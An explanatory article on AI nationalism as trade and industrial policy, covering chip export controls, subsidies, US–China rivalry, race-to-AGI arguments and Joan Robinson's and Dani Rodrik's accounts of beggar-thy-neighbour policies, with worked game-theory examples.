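# AI nationalism as beggar-thy-neighbour policy, and its effects on AI safety and global welfare

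## AI nationalism and the policies it covers

AI nationalism refers to government policies that advance a country's own artificial intelligence (AI) and, intentionally or not, hamper the production or trade of foreign AI. In November 2025, for example, China's government reportedly ordered state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems. The order covers new projects and those less than 30 per cent complete, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a public database of government measures that affect trade.

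Chinese chip designers gain the customers that foreign designers lose. The data centres may have to pay more for slower chips, in which case Chinese taxpayers bear part of the cost. If the guaranteed sales help Chinese factories learn, buyers in other countries may eventually get cheaper chips. Economists want to know which policies benefit a country at others' expense, which harm the country that adopts them, and which benefit other countries in the long run. People who work on AI safety also worry that governments competing in this way will let their developers take more risks.

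### AI nationalism and its neighbours

The definition above follows Susan Ariel Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University. In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, Aaronson (2024) used the term "AI nationalism" only for policies that both advance domestic AI and hinder AI made elsewhere.

AI sovereignty, as distinct from AI nationalism, is a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate the AI systems it depends on. This definition is close to the legal scholar Luca Belli's, but other writers ask for more. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, defines sovereignty as being able and willing to develop the whole "AI stack" with the country's own infrastructure, factories, data and workforce. A writer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls a wholly domestic stack "strong" sovereignty and one partly controlled by trusted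 allies "weak" sovereignty. The definition matters because a middle-sized country can learn to understand and regulate AI while buying its chips abroad, but hardly any country could build everything at home. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and judge that complexity difficult for any country to master.

Industrial policy is older and broader than AI nationalism. It covers any deliberate government action to change which industries a country has, from shipbuilding to software, through subsidies, purchases, tariffs or rules. Protectionism is government intervention intended to make domestic producers dominate the home market.

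Actual programmes show how these notions differ. Japan's government runs a data-sharing scheme that it has declared open to foreign companies. The European Union (EU) is building "AI factories", supercomputing centres where start-ups can train models, and admits only European entities. Both are industrial policy and may add to sovereignty, but only the European scheme fits the narrow definition of AI nationalism, even though its designers did not aim to distort trade. A ban on selling chips to a rival is also AI nationalism, but it is hardly protectionism in the usual sense, because it keeps domestic goods out of a foreign market and leaves the home market unchanged.

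### From Hogarth's prediction to Aaronson's papers

The term goes back to June 2018, when the venture capitalist Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, predicted that progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics. He expected it to unsettle relations between states by creating vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, by changing warfare, and by speeding up science itself, which he thought might matter most. He thought governments would have to respond, and listed nine things they could do, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The list runs from funding university research, through subsidised venture capital, state purchases and blocked takeovers, to nationalisation. He predicted that governments would use the rarer measures much more. He was troubled by the case of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million, and asked whether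 Britain should have stopped the sale or should even reverse it.

All nine actions concern a country's own companies and institutions. They do not include refusing to sell a rival the inputs it needs, which the United States began doing on a large scale with its 2022 chip controls. Hogarth criticised the AI nationalism he foresaw and wanted AI to become a global public good, but he also thought that smaller countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore should protect their AI firms in the meantime, so that they would have a say when the larger powers came to bargain.

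The New Statesman (2019), a British magazine, repeated the prediction within a year. Later writers gave the term a more hostile sense. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, treats AI nationalism mainly as a way of talking about AI as an arms race whose single winner gains economic, political and military dominance. The institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on national industrial policies, uses the term in the plural.

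Aaronson brought the term into trade research. In a longer work, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) widened it to cover sovereign AI policies in general, preferring it to "AI sovereignty" because these policies are "oriented towards the nation". This wider sense includes scholarship programmes as well as export bans. The narrower sense in her 2024 paper is better suited to studying harm.

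Her 2025 article addresses four questions. The first is what nations are doing to nurture AI within their borders, which she studies through process tracing, a social science method in which the researcher follows a single case closely to find what caused what. The second is whether some of these actions distort trade, and here she looks at two inputs, data and computing infrastructure. The third is whether some amount to "beggar thy neighbour" policies, which (roughly) benefit one country at the expense of others. This depends mostly on whether American and allied limits on capital, data and chips make it harder for China to compete. The fourth is what follows from these policies, and for this she draws on existing work in economics and governance.

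Aaronson calls her cases "selective, descriptive and incomplete" and notes that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies. Those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI, above all the United States, China and the EU. A study of this design can establish that governments take such measures and what reasons they give, but it cannot measure the damage. It also cannot show how common AI nationalism is, because its cases were picked for looking like AI nationalism.

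### The inputs, and where a government can intervene

A developer builds an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on a large body of data. This takes chips, data centres, electricity, skilled staff, and investors willing to fund the work before it earns any revenue. Other firms then build products on the finished model. A government can intervene at any of these points, to help its own developers or hinder foreign ones.

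| Input | Helping domestic developers | Hampering foreign ones |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Subsidise power generation | Reserve scarce grid connections for domestic operators |
| Chips | Subsidise factories and design firms | Ban or license exports of chips and of the machines that make them |
| Computing power | Open state supercomputers to start-ups, or give them vouchers for data-centre time | Shut foreign firms out of such schemes |
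| Data | Pool public and private data | Forbid transfers abroad, or require storage at home |
| Capital | Invest directly or subsidise venture funds | Block foreign investors, or forbid domestic ones to fund a rival |
| Skilled people | Fund research posts, or pay experts to move in | Stop domestic experts from helping firms in a rival country |
| Models | Buy from domestic developers | Make state bodies replace foreign software |

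Money is only one of the means governments use. The Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* distinguishes five types of intervention: binding rules, softer guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. Informal influence seldom leaves a public record.

Intervention in one input tends to prompt intervention elsewhere. American chip controls made computing more expensive in China, and by March 2024 about seventeen Chinese city governments had pledged vouchers to help AI start-ups pay for it, according to press reports that Aaronson cites.

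How a country is connected to an input also matters. Liu and Turobov count the supply-chain positions held by a country's companies separately from those on its soil. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips for others. The Swiss government therefore has more to gain from rules that apply to a company wherever it operates, and the Vietnamese government from rules that apply to activity within its borders. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection amounts to control.

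Few governments can afford all the policies in the table. In 2018 Hogarth thought that Germany or Singapore could compete with the United States and China on computing power, because the leading companies were spending only hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2025 Aaronson listed a Saudi plan to invest $40 billion and an EU plan for 200 billion, and concluded that most countries could not match such sums.

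### Four kinds of policy

Nearly all the measures in the table fall under one of four headings.

Support for domestic firms covers grants, cheap loans, tax relief and public computing. Global Trade Alert's *United Kingdom* (2025) lists one example, a plan worth up to £2 billion for national computing infrastructure that the British government launched in July 2025.

Governments can limit rivals' access to something they need by withholding it or setting conditions on it. Under a January 2026 rule, the American government lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain advanced chips to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

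Data restrictions limit where people may store or send data. Russia, for example, requires firms to store and process certain data about its citizens inside the country.

Some policies steer buyers towards domestic suppliers, as the Chinese order on data-centre chips does. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act, which Global Trade Alert's *EU* entry classes as a "local content incentive", a reward for using domestically made inputs.

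Some policies fit under more than one heading. An American rule that took effect in 2025 restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and some other countries, so it is both a limit on data and a limit on rivals' access. Blocking a foreign takeover preserves a domestic firm and also keeps its technology from the bidder. Such policies should be judged by what they do, whichever heading they are listed under.

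### How many such measures there are

Most published counts of these policies cover all strategic industries or all trade. The closest to a count for AI is in a World Trade Organization (WTO) release reposted by eTrade for all, a digital trade partnership. By that count, bans, quotas and similar restrictions on AI-related goods rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024, mostly because of richer countries.

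The WTO (2026) counted 1,229 new trade measures on goods of all kinds in 2025 and 1,048 in the first half of 2026. Of those in 2026, 333 made trade harder, more than in the whole of 2025, and 466 made it easier. Import restrictions introduced since 2009 and still in force cover 21.3 per cent of world imports, the highest share since the WTO began monitoring.

Global Trade Alert tracks measures that treat foreign firms worse than domestic ones. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) uses its records to count selective industrial measures in China, the EU and the United States. It found about 1,100 a year between 2009 and 2019, around 1,800 a year in 2020 and 2021, and close to 1,900 a year from 2022 to 2024. The rise began with the pandemic but did not reverse after it. Global Trade Alert's *Industrial Policy* page lists 574 new subsidy measures by China, 354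 by the United States and 255 by Italy between January 2025 and late July 2026. Angeles and Sancho (2026), in *GTA Monthly Roundup*, identified faster support for AI, chips and quantum technology as one of the trends of June 2026.

The number of measures is a poor guide to their size. The database counts Britain's £2 billion plan and the Chinese order on chips as one intervention each. Koopman and Huang (2025), in *Industrial Policy in a Strategically Contested Global Economy*, cite a comparison by the economist Uri Dadush. In 2019 Global Trade Alert listed 79 harmful interventions affecting France, 55 of them subsidies. Most of the subsidies were loans from the European Investment Bank on roughly market terms, and their grant element came to about €140 million, or 0.02 per cent of France's fixed investment. By contrast, three American laws passed from 2021 onwards carried $805 billion.

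In this database, "harmful" means that a measure discriminates against foreign commercial interests. The definition does not account for benefits to foreign customers, such as lower prices for subsidised chips. Differences in disclosure may also skew the ranking, because a government that publishes every grant will appear to intervene more than one that hides them.

Economists get around the problem either by measuring the money or by using a trade model to infer subsidy rates from the counts. In June 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, released a database of the support that 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups received between 2005 and 2024. *OECD data show China-based semiconductor makers receive outsized industrial support* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that subsidies in 2023 and 2024 were at their highest since the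 global financial crisis. *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors* (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, 2026) uses the trade-model method to infer subsidy rates for 2015 to 2023.

Trade can grow even as restrictions increase. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* projects growth of 4.6 per cent for the year, with goods that enable AI among the main causes. Trade might have grown faster without the restrictions, but counting them cannot show whether it would have.

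### Four economic ideas

A spillover is an effect of one country's policy on people in another, and it can be good or bad. When a subsidised exporter takes sales from a foreign competitor, the competitor's workers are harmed. Chipmaking also has good spillovers, because manufacturers learn by doing. Thurk and colleagues, in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate that a substantial part of this learning crosses borders through the customers and suppliers that different factories share. They add that firms can choose to withhold such knowledge, so a government that cuts these ties may lose the benefit for everyone.

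The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. Suppose a country sells chips at $1,000 each and buys oil at $100 a barrel, so one chip pays for ten barrels. If the country restricts chip exports and the world price rises to $1,200, one chip pays for twelve. Foreign chip buyers pay for the extra two barrels, so the price change moves income from one country to another without creating any. Some buyers also go without chips, and nobody gains what they lose. A subsidy to chip exporters lowers the price instead, which hurts rival producers abroad and helps foreign customers.

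Economies of scale occur when a firm's or industry's unit cost falls as it produces more. They are strong in AI because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $10 a year to serve each user. With 100 million users, the first year's cost per user is $20. If a foreign government steers half of them to a domestic competitor, the cost rises to $30. Losing those customers makes the developer less competitive everywhere, including in countries that took no part in the dispute.

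In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Suppose two governments are deciding whether to subsidise their AI firms. If neither does, each country gets a benefit of 3. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Subsidising is better for each country whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so both subsidise and get 2 instead of 3. An agreement not to subsidise would help them both, provided each could trust the other to keep it.

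The dilemma depends on those numbers, however. If a subsidy costs the home country more than it brings in, a sensible government won't offer it, whatever its rivals do and even without a treaty. Sometimes countries also do best together by subsidizing more, in a coordinated way. Koopman and Huang describe a model by Ahmad Lashkaripour and Volodymyr Lugovskyy in which governments that only refrain from open protectionism gain little or even lose, while governments that coordinate their subsidies across industries gain a great deal.

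### The claims to be tested

The case against AI nationalism rests on four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true: rivalry pushes states into these policies, the policies harm other countries, the rivalry lowers safety standards, and the world ends up worse off.

The timing of states' measures offers some evidence that rivals push them into these policies. *How Denial Funds the Capacity it is Meant to Block* (Martín Espejo, 2026) finds that each tightening of access to advanced technology by the United States and its partners came with a new wave of Chinese state support for the same industries. But China set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the American chip controls, so provocation cannot be the whole explanation. Governments may also want these policies for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as jobs or the wishes of a large domestic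 firm.

The claim that AI nationalism harms others is partly true by definition, at least in Aaronson's narrow sense, because a policy counts as AI nationalism only if it hampers foreign AI. It is still unclear how large the damage is and whether foreign customers gain enough to offset foreign producers' losses.

The safety argument against AI nationalism is that governments afraid of falling behind will demand less of their developers, and that developers will test models less before releasing them. In 2018, Hogarth predicted that an arms race would speed up AI development, and he urged investment in research to reduce the risks. But faster development is not necessarily less careful, and counting subsidies or export bans doesn't show whether it is.

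The last claim holds only if total losses across all countries outweigh total gains. Rotunno and colleagues conclude that recent subsidies and tariffs lower global welfare. Their model covers strategic sectors in general, of which AI is only a part, and deals with the effects of trade and production. It would not count the harm from a serious AI accident or the benefit of avoiding one through a slower race.

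## Why governments favour their own AI industries

Governments have five main motives for favouring domestic AI. They expect income from hosting the industry, their voters like to see public money spent at home, they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off, they want a military advantage, and their own firms press them for help. Whether these motives put countries in conflict depends largely on whether each country wants to be ahead of the others or only to meet its own needs.

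Suppose country A has 100,000 advanced chips and country B has 80,000. If each needs 50,000 to run its hospitals, tax offices and army, both have enough, and A gains nothing when B loses some. But if A wants the largest possible lead, a chip that B loses is worth as much to A as a chip that A gains. The contest is then zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses, and A has as much reason to hamper foreign AI as to build its own. Countries that only want enough can still clash when chips are scarce. Making more chips would end that conflict, but it wouldn't end a contest for the lead, because the two countries can't both be ahead.

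### Income and jobs at home

A country that hosts AI companies can tax their profits, and its workers earn the wages. These gains justify a subsidy only if they exceed the cost of the researchers and capital the companies use, and if that surplus, which economists call a technological rent, lasts long enough to more than repay the subsidy. Whether it will last is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* raises the question of which parts of the supply chain will become commodities, with many interchangeable suppliers and thin margins, and which will stay profitable.

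AI models may be a poor investment for governments. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, found that open-source models have consistently caught up with the leading ones within months. If this continues, competitors may undercut a subsidised developer before taxpayers recover their money. The pattern may change, however, because the leading firms are trying to stop others from copying their models cheaply.

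Much of the economic gain from AI also goes to whoever uses it. A hospital that reads scans faster with a cheap foreign model benefits even if its country has no AI developers. To get this part of the gain, a country needs access to good models but doesn't need to lead in developing them.

Voters also want public money spent at home, whether or not their country leads in AI. Suppose a domestic supplier charges £120 million for a system that a foreign one sells for £100 million. The extra £20 million makes sense only if the contract creates jobs or skills worth that much and the same people would not have found equally good work elsewhere. Politicians may buy the domestic system even if these conditions aren't met, because voters notice a new data centre more readily than a saving.

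There is little direct evidence of how much this motive matters in AI. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real geopolitical need does. But domestic pressure comes from firms and parties as well as voters, and these groups can disagree. In *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) reported that much of President Trump's political movement favours regulating AI, while several prominent technology executives opposed it.

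### The risk of losing a supplier

Governments that depend on foreign AI have some reason to fear being cut off. Buyers of oil can usually find another seller, but Späth points out that several layers of the AI supply chain have only one or two suppliers, with no substitute in the near term. According to Lawfare, the American government used export controls in June 2026 to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

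To justify building a domestic industry, a government would have to show that a cut-off is reasonably likely, that cheaper safeguards (such as a second foreign supplier or an open model on its own computers) would not be enough, and that the domestic industry would keep working without the foreign supplier. The last condition is hard to meet because a national AI model that runs on imported chips replaces dependence on a foreign AI supplier with dependence on a foreign chip supplier.

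Späth concludes that no state outside the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer, whatever it spends. The others can only choose among forms of "managed dependency", in which they pick their suppliers, spread the risk and bargain over terms. Späth argues that most of them are wasting effort competing at the frontier, where they cannot win, when they could get "strategically sufficient" AI without doing so. A country can achieve this sufficiency without making any other country less secure.

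### Military advantage

Armed forces already gain from AI. Späth reports that the American system Maven helped planners select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours for the opening attack on Iran in February 2026. In tests, a team of 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and staffing, not whether the planners chose the right targets.

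*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that no authority stands above states, so each must protect itself and watch its strength relative to others. It argues that capable AI agents could do the work of skilled staff, which would let a country turn money directly into labour. The country's power would then depend on how good its AI was and how many chips it had to run it on. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company with American military contracts, at the time.

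Their military argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it could speed up every kind of weapons research. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure could subdue its rivals but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. If it could also locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile, it would have what they call a "strategic monopoly", meaning that its rivals would be at its mercy.

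Hendrycks and his co-authors think that any state's attempt at an AI monopoly endangers all states, because that state might lose control of its AI or might succeed. They therefore do not recommend trying. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage such a project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and they expect this threat to deter every state, much as nuclear weapons do. They want to control the movement of chips chiefly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. They also want the United States to make advanced chips at home, because so much production is in Taiwan, which China claims. Securing the supply of chips in this way would make sense even for a government with no wish to lead in AI.

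Military advantage justifies trying to lead in AI only if the lead can be turned into usable force and lasts long enough to matter. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy and logistics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. It also cites others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

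Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter an attack. But how much they need depends on what the other side has. If a rival doubles its forces, even a purely defensive government may feel obliged to expand its own, so seeking deterrence can turn into an arms race.

### Is there a race with a finish line?

American officials often describe the contest with China as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out what someone must believe to think that a country should run it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The case for racing assumes that:

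- developers can build AGI soon;
- whoever controls it alone will be able to dominate everyone else;
- a country's security depends on who that is;
- some other country is racing or soon will be.

On these assumptions, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma over racing like the earlier one over subsidies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would bring domination and that rivals are bound to race. They also observe that a race needs a clearly defined end, and that "there is no GDP race", though every government wants economic growth. Domination would be such an end, but without it a country that falls behind can catch up later, so it has much less reason to take desperate measures.

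China's public plans do not look like an attempt to reach AGI first. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of a study of the race story, China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government also has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led attempt would require. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear intent on racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the only real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

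Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, though, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Späth thinks that the contest is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and that only other countries can treat it differently.

Officials can also compete for market share rather than AGI. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This contest has no finish line, but a larger American share still means a smaller one for everyone else. The objection to the race metaphor therefore weakens the case for extreme haste, but it doesn't remove ordinary commercial rivalry.

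### What domestic firms ask for

When firms ask for subsidies or lighter rules in the name of national strength, their request has merit only if the country would benefit too. Relaxing a safety rule, for example, is justified only if the rule slows developers down, foreign rivals do not face similar delays, and falling behind would do the country more harm than the rule prevents. Firms know a good deal about their own delays but have an interest in exaggerating them.

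According to the AI Now Institute, opponents of regulation have invoked rivalry with China since the mid-2010s. It says they used this argument against proposals including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of competition reforms and an AI accountability bill. More recently, it argues, companies have also cited the race with China to seek investment and other support from the state. OpenAI presented wider freedom to train on copyrighted work as a matter of national security.

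The institute also shows that the argument can hurt some of the firms that benefit from rivalry. Nvidia lost customers because of export controls, which it opposed. It also promoted "sovereign AI" to governments that wanted their own systems, which would need its chips.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how such arguments reach legislators, using six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that serves the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the third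 belief "AI nationalism", using the term differently from Aaronson, who studies trade policies.

Company witnesses presented light regulation as the American approach or as a way to stay ahead of rival countries. Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia, contrasted America's "market-driven approach" with China's state-driven one and warned senators against copying Chinese rules, though he agreed that "something needs to be done". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses, so as not to hinder innovation. William Dally of Nvidia appealed more directly to rivalry, asking senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce Communist Party values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

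Leach gives examples but no counts, so the study can't show how often witnesses argued this way. It also can't show that they changed any senator's mind, because American politicians had their own reasons to worry about China. Leach describes industry as ten of sixteen participants, but the study's own list has 21 participants, with eight wholly in the technology industry and five more partly or formerly in it.

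The argument was more explicit at a Senate hearing in May 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites. Senator Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, at least one with every proposal. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

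A case from May 2026 shows how hard it is to measure the effect of such lobbying. Trump postponed an executive order that, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), set out a voluntary framework for developers to share new models with the government before release. He said that "we're leading China" and that he wanted nothing to get in the way. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him in the hours before. But one of its sources said the main reason was Trump's dislike of regulation, and Musk denied pressing him, PYMNTS reported. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. The delay was short, as an order in June did call for a voluntary framework.

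### How one side's defence alarms the other

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the second state takes similar steps. American and Chinese policy since 2017 fits this pattern fairly well.

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed people in American technology and defence. In 2021 an American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans", and recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to that equipment and to advanced chips.

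Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with reduced specifications that it could still sell in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s and released it in January 2025. R1 was competitive with its American rivals but used a small fraction of the computing power people assumed they needed.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and online forums in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. American officials saw DeepSeek's success as a reason for more export controls, and a House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the existing ones and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, concluded in a March 2025 article that controls could not hold back Chinese AI and that sanctions only forced Chinese firms to innovate on their own.

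In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. By August China's government had summoned Nvidia over an alleged capability of its chips, which the company denied. In an analysis that month, the University of Technology Sydney predicted bans on government purchases and a harder push for self-sufficiency (UTS, 2025). In November China ordered state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. On 30 April 2026 American regulators tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Zhang (2026) describes sharp protests from Beijing.

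The order of these events does not prove that each caused the next, since China's national semiconductor fund is older than the American controls. Many people on the forums that Liu and Widder studied also didn't share the official readings. Chinese engineers who cheered R1 pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software, and American Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price.

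## What makes a policy beggar-thy-neighbour

American and Chinese officials have answered each other's restrictions with more of their own, much as governments did in the 1930s. Facing mass unemployment, those governments tried to create jobs at home by taking trade from other countries, which then did the same to them. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson analysed this behaviour in her 1937 essay *Beggar-My-Neighbour Remedies for Unemployment*. Writers on AI now use her term in several senses, so whether an AI policy is "beggar-thy-neighbour" depends on which sense is meant.

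### Moving unemployment abroad

A country's trade balance is the value of its exports minus the value of its imports. Robinson argued that when a government improves this balance, its exporters and the home industries that compete with imports hire more workers. Those workers spend part of their wages on home-produced goods, which creates more jobs. But one country's exports are another's imports, so all countries' balances add up to zero. If one country improves its balance by £100 million, the balance of the rest of the world worsens by the same amount, and jobs disappear there. Investment at home, such as a government-funded railway, creates jobs without taking any from abroad, so world employment rises.

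Robinson listed four main ways to improve the trade balance: letting the currency fall, cutting wages, subsidising exports, and restricting imports with tariffs or quotas. She compared them to the four suits in a pack of cards, since a country could take a trick by playing a higher card from any suit.

Other countries retaliated, however, so the gains did not last. Trade shrank, and countries lost the benefits of specialising in what they made best. Robinson thought total economic activity would probably fall too, because central banks tended to raise interest rates when their country's trade balance worsened but were slower to cut them when it improved, so rates rose overall.

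Free traders of the time said that answering a foreign tariff with one's own was as senseless as dropping rocks into one's harbours because other countries had rocky coasts. Robinson accepted this as an argument about efficiency, but she thought that after a round or two, a country that refused to join in would suffer so much unemployment that the demand for retaliation would become irresistible.

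Historians disagree about how well this account fits the 1930s. Albers (2019) finds that currency devaluations provoked a wave of retaliation, in which Belgium, Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands introduced discriminatory quotas, anti-dumping tariffs or both. Ljungberg's *The Myth of Competitive Devaluations in the 1930s* (2020) challenges the usual view that devaluations took trade from other countries, by examining the trade of 14 industrialised countries from 1929 to 1939. If that view were right, a country should have exported more to the partners against which its currency fell, and imported less from them. Both historians could be right, because a government may retaliate against a devaluation it believes is harmful even if the harm is small.

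Robinson's argument depends on widespread unemployment, which makes it hard to apply to AI. AI developers are short of chips and experienced engineers, and those engineers have plenty of work. A government that subsidises AI mostly draws people and capital away from other industries, so it isn't moving unemployment abroad. To call AI policies beggar-thy-neighbour, economists need a definition that covers gains other than jobs.

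### When harm is essential to the gain

In *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik (2019) calls a policy beggar-thy-neighbour only if the harm to other countries is essential to the gain at home, not just a side effect, and the world as a whole loses.

The harm is essential if the country would gain nothing from a version of the policy that was harmless abroad. Suppose a country that mines most of the world's supply of a rare metal restricts exports to push up the price. Its gain is the extra money that foreign buyers pay, so it can't gain unless they lose. Now suppose it subsidises research instead, and its engineers learn to make better chips. Foreign chipmakers may lose sales, but the country would have the better chips even if they didn't. Rodrik drew a similar contrast in a 2024 column for Project Syndicate, accepting that Chinese research subsidies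 and a Chinese ban on exporting rare earths would both hurt other countries but counting only the ban as beggar-thy-neighbour.

Restricting exports of the metal also leaves the world as a whole worse off, because some foreign factories go without it, like the chip buyers in the earlier example. In 2019 Rodrik made this global loss part of the definition of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, but in the Project Syndicate column he says only that such policies are "generally negative-sum", which allows for exceptions.

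Few policies meet both conditions. Rodrik could think of only four straightforward kinds:

- tariffs that a large country uses to push down the price of its imports;
- international monopolies and cartels;
- attempts to run a trade surplus, as in the 1930s;
- pure tax havens, which attract companies' paper profits but no factories.

He leaves out most industrial policy, including subsidies that shift profits from a foreign firm to a domestic one, because customers in other countries get lower prices.

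Security policies are harder to classify. If a government restricts chip exports to weaken a rival's army, it gains only if the rival loses. But the gain is in safety rather than income, and whether the world as a whole loses depends partly on how the restriction affects the risk of war.

### Why each country acts anyway

Rodrik explains with a simple model why countries adopt such policies even though they all end up worse off. There are two countries, home and foreign, and each chooses how far to pursue a policy such as restricting exports. Home's choice is a_h and the foreign country's is a_f, where 0 means doing nothing. Their welfare is:

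- Home: w(a_h) + T(a_h − a_f)
- Foreign: w(a_f) − T(a_h − a_f)

Here w is the policy's effect on the country that adopts it, excluding any transfer from abroad, and T is that transfer. If the home country pursues the policy further than the foreign country does, T is positive, and the foreign country loses what the home country receives. If both pursue it equally far, T is zero.

Suppose w = −a²/2 and T(x) = x. If home sets a_h to 1 while the foreign country does nothing, home loses 0.5 through w and gains 1 through T, so it ends up with 0.5 and the foreign country with −1. Each cell of the table gives home's result first.

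| | Foreign does nothing | Foreign acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Home does nothing** | 0 and 0 | −1 and 0.5 |
| **Home acts** | 0.5 and −1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier one over subsidies. Each country does better by acting, both when the other doesn't act (0.5 rather than 0) and when it does (−0.5 rather than −1), so both act. The transfers then cancel out, and each country is left with only the cost of its own policy. Neither wants to go beyond 1, because any further increase costs more than it brings in.

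With these numbers, the policy benefits the country that adopts it only through the transfer. Most AI policies also have some domestic purpose. Suppose the policy also teaches domestic workers skills worth 0.5 for each unit of a, so that w = 0.5a − a²/2. A country that ignored the transfer would choose a = 0.5, but one that wants the transfer chooses a = 1.5. If both choose 1.5, each ends up with −0.375. Each would get 0.125 if both chose 0.5, and 0 if both did nothing. The two countries therefore do best by agreeing to limit the policy to 0.5 rather than ban it.

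A large country may prefer the contest to any agreement, because it buys or sells enough to move world prices and so gains a larger transfer from the same policy. Suppose acting still costs each country 0.5, but home's action transfers 3 and the foreign country's only 1. If both act, home ends up with 1.5 and the foreign country with −2.5. Home has no reason to sign an agreement giving both countries 0, even though the contest leaves the world 1 worse off.

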